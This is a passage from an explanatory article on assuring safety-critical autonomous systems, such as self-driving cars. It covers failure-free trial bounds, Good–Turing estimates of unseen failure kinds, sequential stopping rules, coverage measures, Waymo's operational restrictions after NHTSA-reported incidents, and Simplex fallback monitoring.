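The correction may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported school-bus violations had happened after the correction (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Either the correction did not fully fix the failure under the original combination, or other combinations lead to the same behaviour. NHTSA is trying to find the causes.

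### What failure-free trials can show

Statistics can put a limit on the failures that remain, even if nobody knows what they are. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 encounters with pedestrians and no collisions, for example, the bound is 0.003, or one collision in about 333 encounters.

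*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains what the 95 percent means: if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what engineers had reason to believe before the trials. The paper's own method needs only a partial prior belief, such as 80 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, and uses the most pessimistic assumptions that fit it.

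The number of trials soon becomes impractical. To show that the invented car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 encounters, engineers need 300,000 encounters without a collision. A car with the fault tree's original rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ has less than a 3 percent chance of passing this test. Even a car with a rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the limit, would fail about a quarter of the time.

The bound also assumes that the trials represent normal operation. Suppose rain makes the sensors miss more often, as in the earlier example, so that the overall collision rate is 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. If the engineers test only in dry weather, where the rate is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, the car has a 47 percent chance of passing even though its overall rate is more than six times the limit.

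*CUBICS* (2026) deals with this problem by estimating a separate failure probability for each situation, but each situation then needs enough trials of its own. If it rains in 10 percent of the 300,000 encounters, only 30,000 take place in rain, and the bound for rain is 10⁻⁴.

Trials often violate another assumption, that tests are independent. Thousands of drives towards the same dummy in the same light may provide little more evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when independence is in doubt, confidence grows at first as tests pass, but eventually falls if none fail, because the results increasingly suggest that the tests are repeating one another. A few isolated failures can let confidence keep growing, since they show that one test's result does not determine the next.

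Finally, someone has to notice and identify the failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers records that leave unclear which kinds of failure occurred. To be cautious, assessors should calculate their confidence for each possibility and use the lowest figure.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

During development, engineers usually have a log of failures and want to know how many of the next ones will be new to them. The observed frequencies can't answer this, because they divide all the probability among kinds that have already occurred. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the probability of everything else the missing mass. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

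missing mass ≈ N₁/n

Here n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Suppose the invented car has 200 collisions and near misses in 100,000 simulated encounters. Engineers sort them into 12 kinds, six of which have occurred once and two twice. The estimated chance of a new kind of failure is 6/200, or 3 percent, for the next failure and 6/100,000 for the next encounter. Dividing six by the 12 kinds would give 50 percent, which is the share of known kinds seen only once, not the chance of a new one.

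Had any one of the 200 failures occurred last, it would have been of a new kind only if no other failure in the log was of the same kind. This is true of six of them.

The estimate is uncertain when the counts are small. A rough standard error is √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. In this example it is 1.6 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 6 percent. If no kind has occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though the list may be incomplete. Engineers can instead freeze the list and collect 300 new failures. If every new failure is of a kind on the list, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of failures are of kinds missing from it.

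Both calculations assume that the failures are independent, that they come from normal operating conditions and that the controller stays the same. They also depend on how engineers sort the failures. If all collisions count as one kind, no new kind of collision can appear, but if kinds are defined by exact speed and distance, every collision is new and the estimate is 100 percent. A sensible definition groups failures that the same correction would prevent. Even then, the estimate covers only how frequent new kinds of failure are, and a rare one could be the most deadly.

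*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposed this estimate to measure the risk that remains after software testing. It also applies to combinations of conditions. If 80 of 10,000 recorded drives each have a combination of weather, light, road and traffic that no other drive shares, the next drive has about a 0.8 percent chance of having an unrecorded combination. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to combinations that have occurred, but too rarely to assess reliably.

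### Deciding when to stop testing

Testers who recalculate a bound after every trial and stop once it looks low enough will stop too early more than the stated 5 percent of the time, because each check is another opportunity for a low value to occur by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound that remains valid however often testers check it.

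The method uses imaginary bets to test whether the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least u. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that each test will not produce a new kind. After each test, the stake is multiplied by 1 + λ(u − x), where x is 1 if the test produced a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. If the chance is at least u, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. If the stake reaches 20, testers can therefore conclude that the chance has fallen below u.

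With u = 0.01 and λ = 1, the stake reaches 20 after about 300 tests without a new kind of failure, which agrees with the 3/n rule. But a single new kind would reduce the stake by 99 percent. Li and colleagues therefore average over many bet sizes and starting times, so that discoveries early in testing do not weaken the bound later.

In tests on records of real work by AI coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checking, and even than one valid only at a single time chosen in advance. The calculation requires only a record of whether each test produced a new kind of failure, so engineers could also use it for a braking system. Simulated tests would not follow the real distribution of conditions, but an extension of the method can correct for the difference if it is known.

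### Proposals for measuring coverage

Statistical bounds do not show engineers where to look for the missing failures. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, addresses this question. It grew out of a seminar in Shonan, a coastal region of Japan, and proposes measuring coverage in three ways:

- how many of the relevant objects, relations and changes of state the tests have included
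- how many known failure modes, hazardous interactions and dangerous combinations of conditions they have included
- how thoroughly they have explored the edges of safe operation, such as the limits of a proof or the switch to a degraded mode

For the invented car, the first measure would record whether any test had a pedestrian step out from behind a van. The second would record whether the road was wet at the time, and the third whether the van's distance from the car was close to the car's stopping distance.

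The agenda contains no experiment showing that these measures find more failures. It cites earlier studies in which activating more of a network's neurons did not necessarily expose more faults, which is a reason to look for alternatives. Measures based on objects and relations are easier to connect to a collision, but they can count only what somebody has included in the description of the world, so they would help more with untested combinations of listed conditions than with conditions nobody has listed.

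### Restricting where the system operates

The most direct response to a dangerous combination is to stop operating where it can occur. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, but slowed down instead of stopping. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep its cars away from places where they might meet flooded, higher-speed roads. This protected the fleet of 3,791 vehicles while Waymo worked on a permanent remedy.

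The restriction did not require the cars to judge the depth of the water, because weather reports and maps can show in advance where flooding is likely. Construction zones are less predictable, as a series of events on US freeways in 2026 shows:

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
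| 18 May | Seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes | Waymo narrowed the operating conditions on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November |
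| Mid-November | California barred the cars from its freeways | Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the United States |

The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the next two from Tiền Phong, and the last from The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. According to Waymo, the 11 incidents in October and November caused no collisions or injuries.

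Waymo told NHTSA that the cars in the earlier incidents had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second problem is a failure combination because it requires both a construction zone and another hazard. The June update was meant to fix both. Its limited success, and the three incidents after the November restriction, suggest that a partial restriction is unreliable when the dangerous condition can appear at short notice. A ban on all freeway driving is expensive, but it works even if the car cannot recognise a construction zone.

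### Monitoring and falling back

As a middle option between restricting the system and allowing full operation, engineers can let it run while a monitor checks whether conditions still match those in the analysis. The monitor might check light levels, sensor faults, the network's uncertainty or an assumption derived from the known parts of the system. If the check fails, a simpler controller takes over, an arrangement called a Simplex architecture. The simpler controller only has to keep the system safe, so it can be slow or overcautious and is easier to verify.

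Suppose the invented car has a fallback controller that limits its speed to 9 m/s. On a wet road the car stops in about 10 metres, so it avoids the pedestrian even if its radar is degraded and fog or dark clothing shortens the detection distance to 12 metres. The limit works just as well if the detection distance is shortened by something nobody has listed, such as insects on the camera lens. The monitor only has to detect that the sensors have become unreliable.

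The switch must happen early, however. Slowing from 14 to 9 m/s on a wet road takes another 14 metres, so the car has to switch at least 24.5 metres from the pedestrian, which is its normal stopping distance. The monitor therefore needs to react to the fog or the dirty lens before any pedestrian appears, because one that reacts to the pedestrian is no faster than the original controller.

The National Academies warn that a monitor that uses machine learning to recognise fog or darkness can also make errors that threaten safety. Detecting unfamiliar objects is especially difficult, because networks tend to learn only the features they need for their training task. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other way, the network may not represent the difference. A monitor that uses the same camera as the network may fail in the same fog, which makes the camera a common cause of both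 failures. Separate evidence, such as a weather report or a visibility sensor, is more useful.

An uncertain system does not always have to hand over control. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, for example, the National Academies suggest that it slow down and move closer, which may let it recognise the object.

Some of the necessary techniques already exist. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* cites programs that calculate reachable sets fast enough to decide when to switch controllers, shields that block individual unsafe actions during reinforcement learning, and a safety proof for a learned emergency braking controller combined with a model of the vehicle. It proposes connecting such tools so that proofs determine what a monitor checks, and tests near known failures determine the threshold at which the monitor intervenes. The paper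 stresses that thresholds chosen from tests are not formal guarantees. It does not demonstrate the complete arrangement on a working vehicle, and it leaves open how to combine proofs, test results and field data into one safety claim.

### Returning incidents to the list

Each new incident should add an entry to the list, usually one more general than the incident itself. Engineers can find it by replaying the incident in simulation, removing the conditions that made no difference, and varying the rest. For the hidden police officer, the best entry is probably "a signal remains in force after the person who gave it is out of sight", which also covers an officer behind a bus or a road worker who steps behind a truck.

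Automatic sorting can help with large fleets. Gupta and colleagues mark recordings that fit none of their failure categories as outliers, which may be rare, ambiguous or new failures. People can examine these first and count the new kinds for a Good–Turing estimate. Near misses and traffic violations belong in the log as well. Waymo found its first school-bus case in a drive that led to no collision or citation.

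The National Academies consider such a cycle of collecting data, retraining and checking essential in open worlds. But every correction changes the controller, so failure-free trials of the old version don't directly support a 3/n bound for the new one. If engineers release an update every month, they may never complete 300,000 trials of any version. They need evidence that still applies after an update, such as a proof that depends only on a requirement the new network also meets, or evidence about a fallback controller that they leave unchanged.
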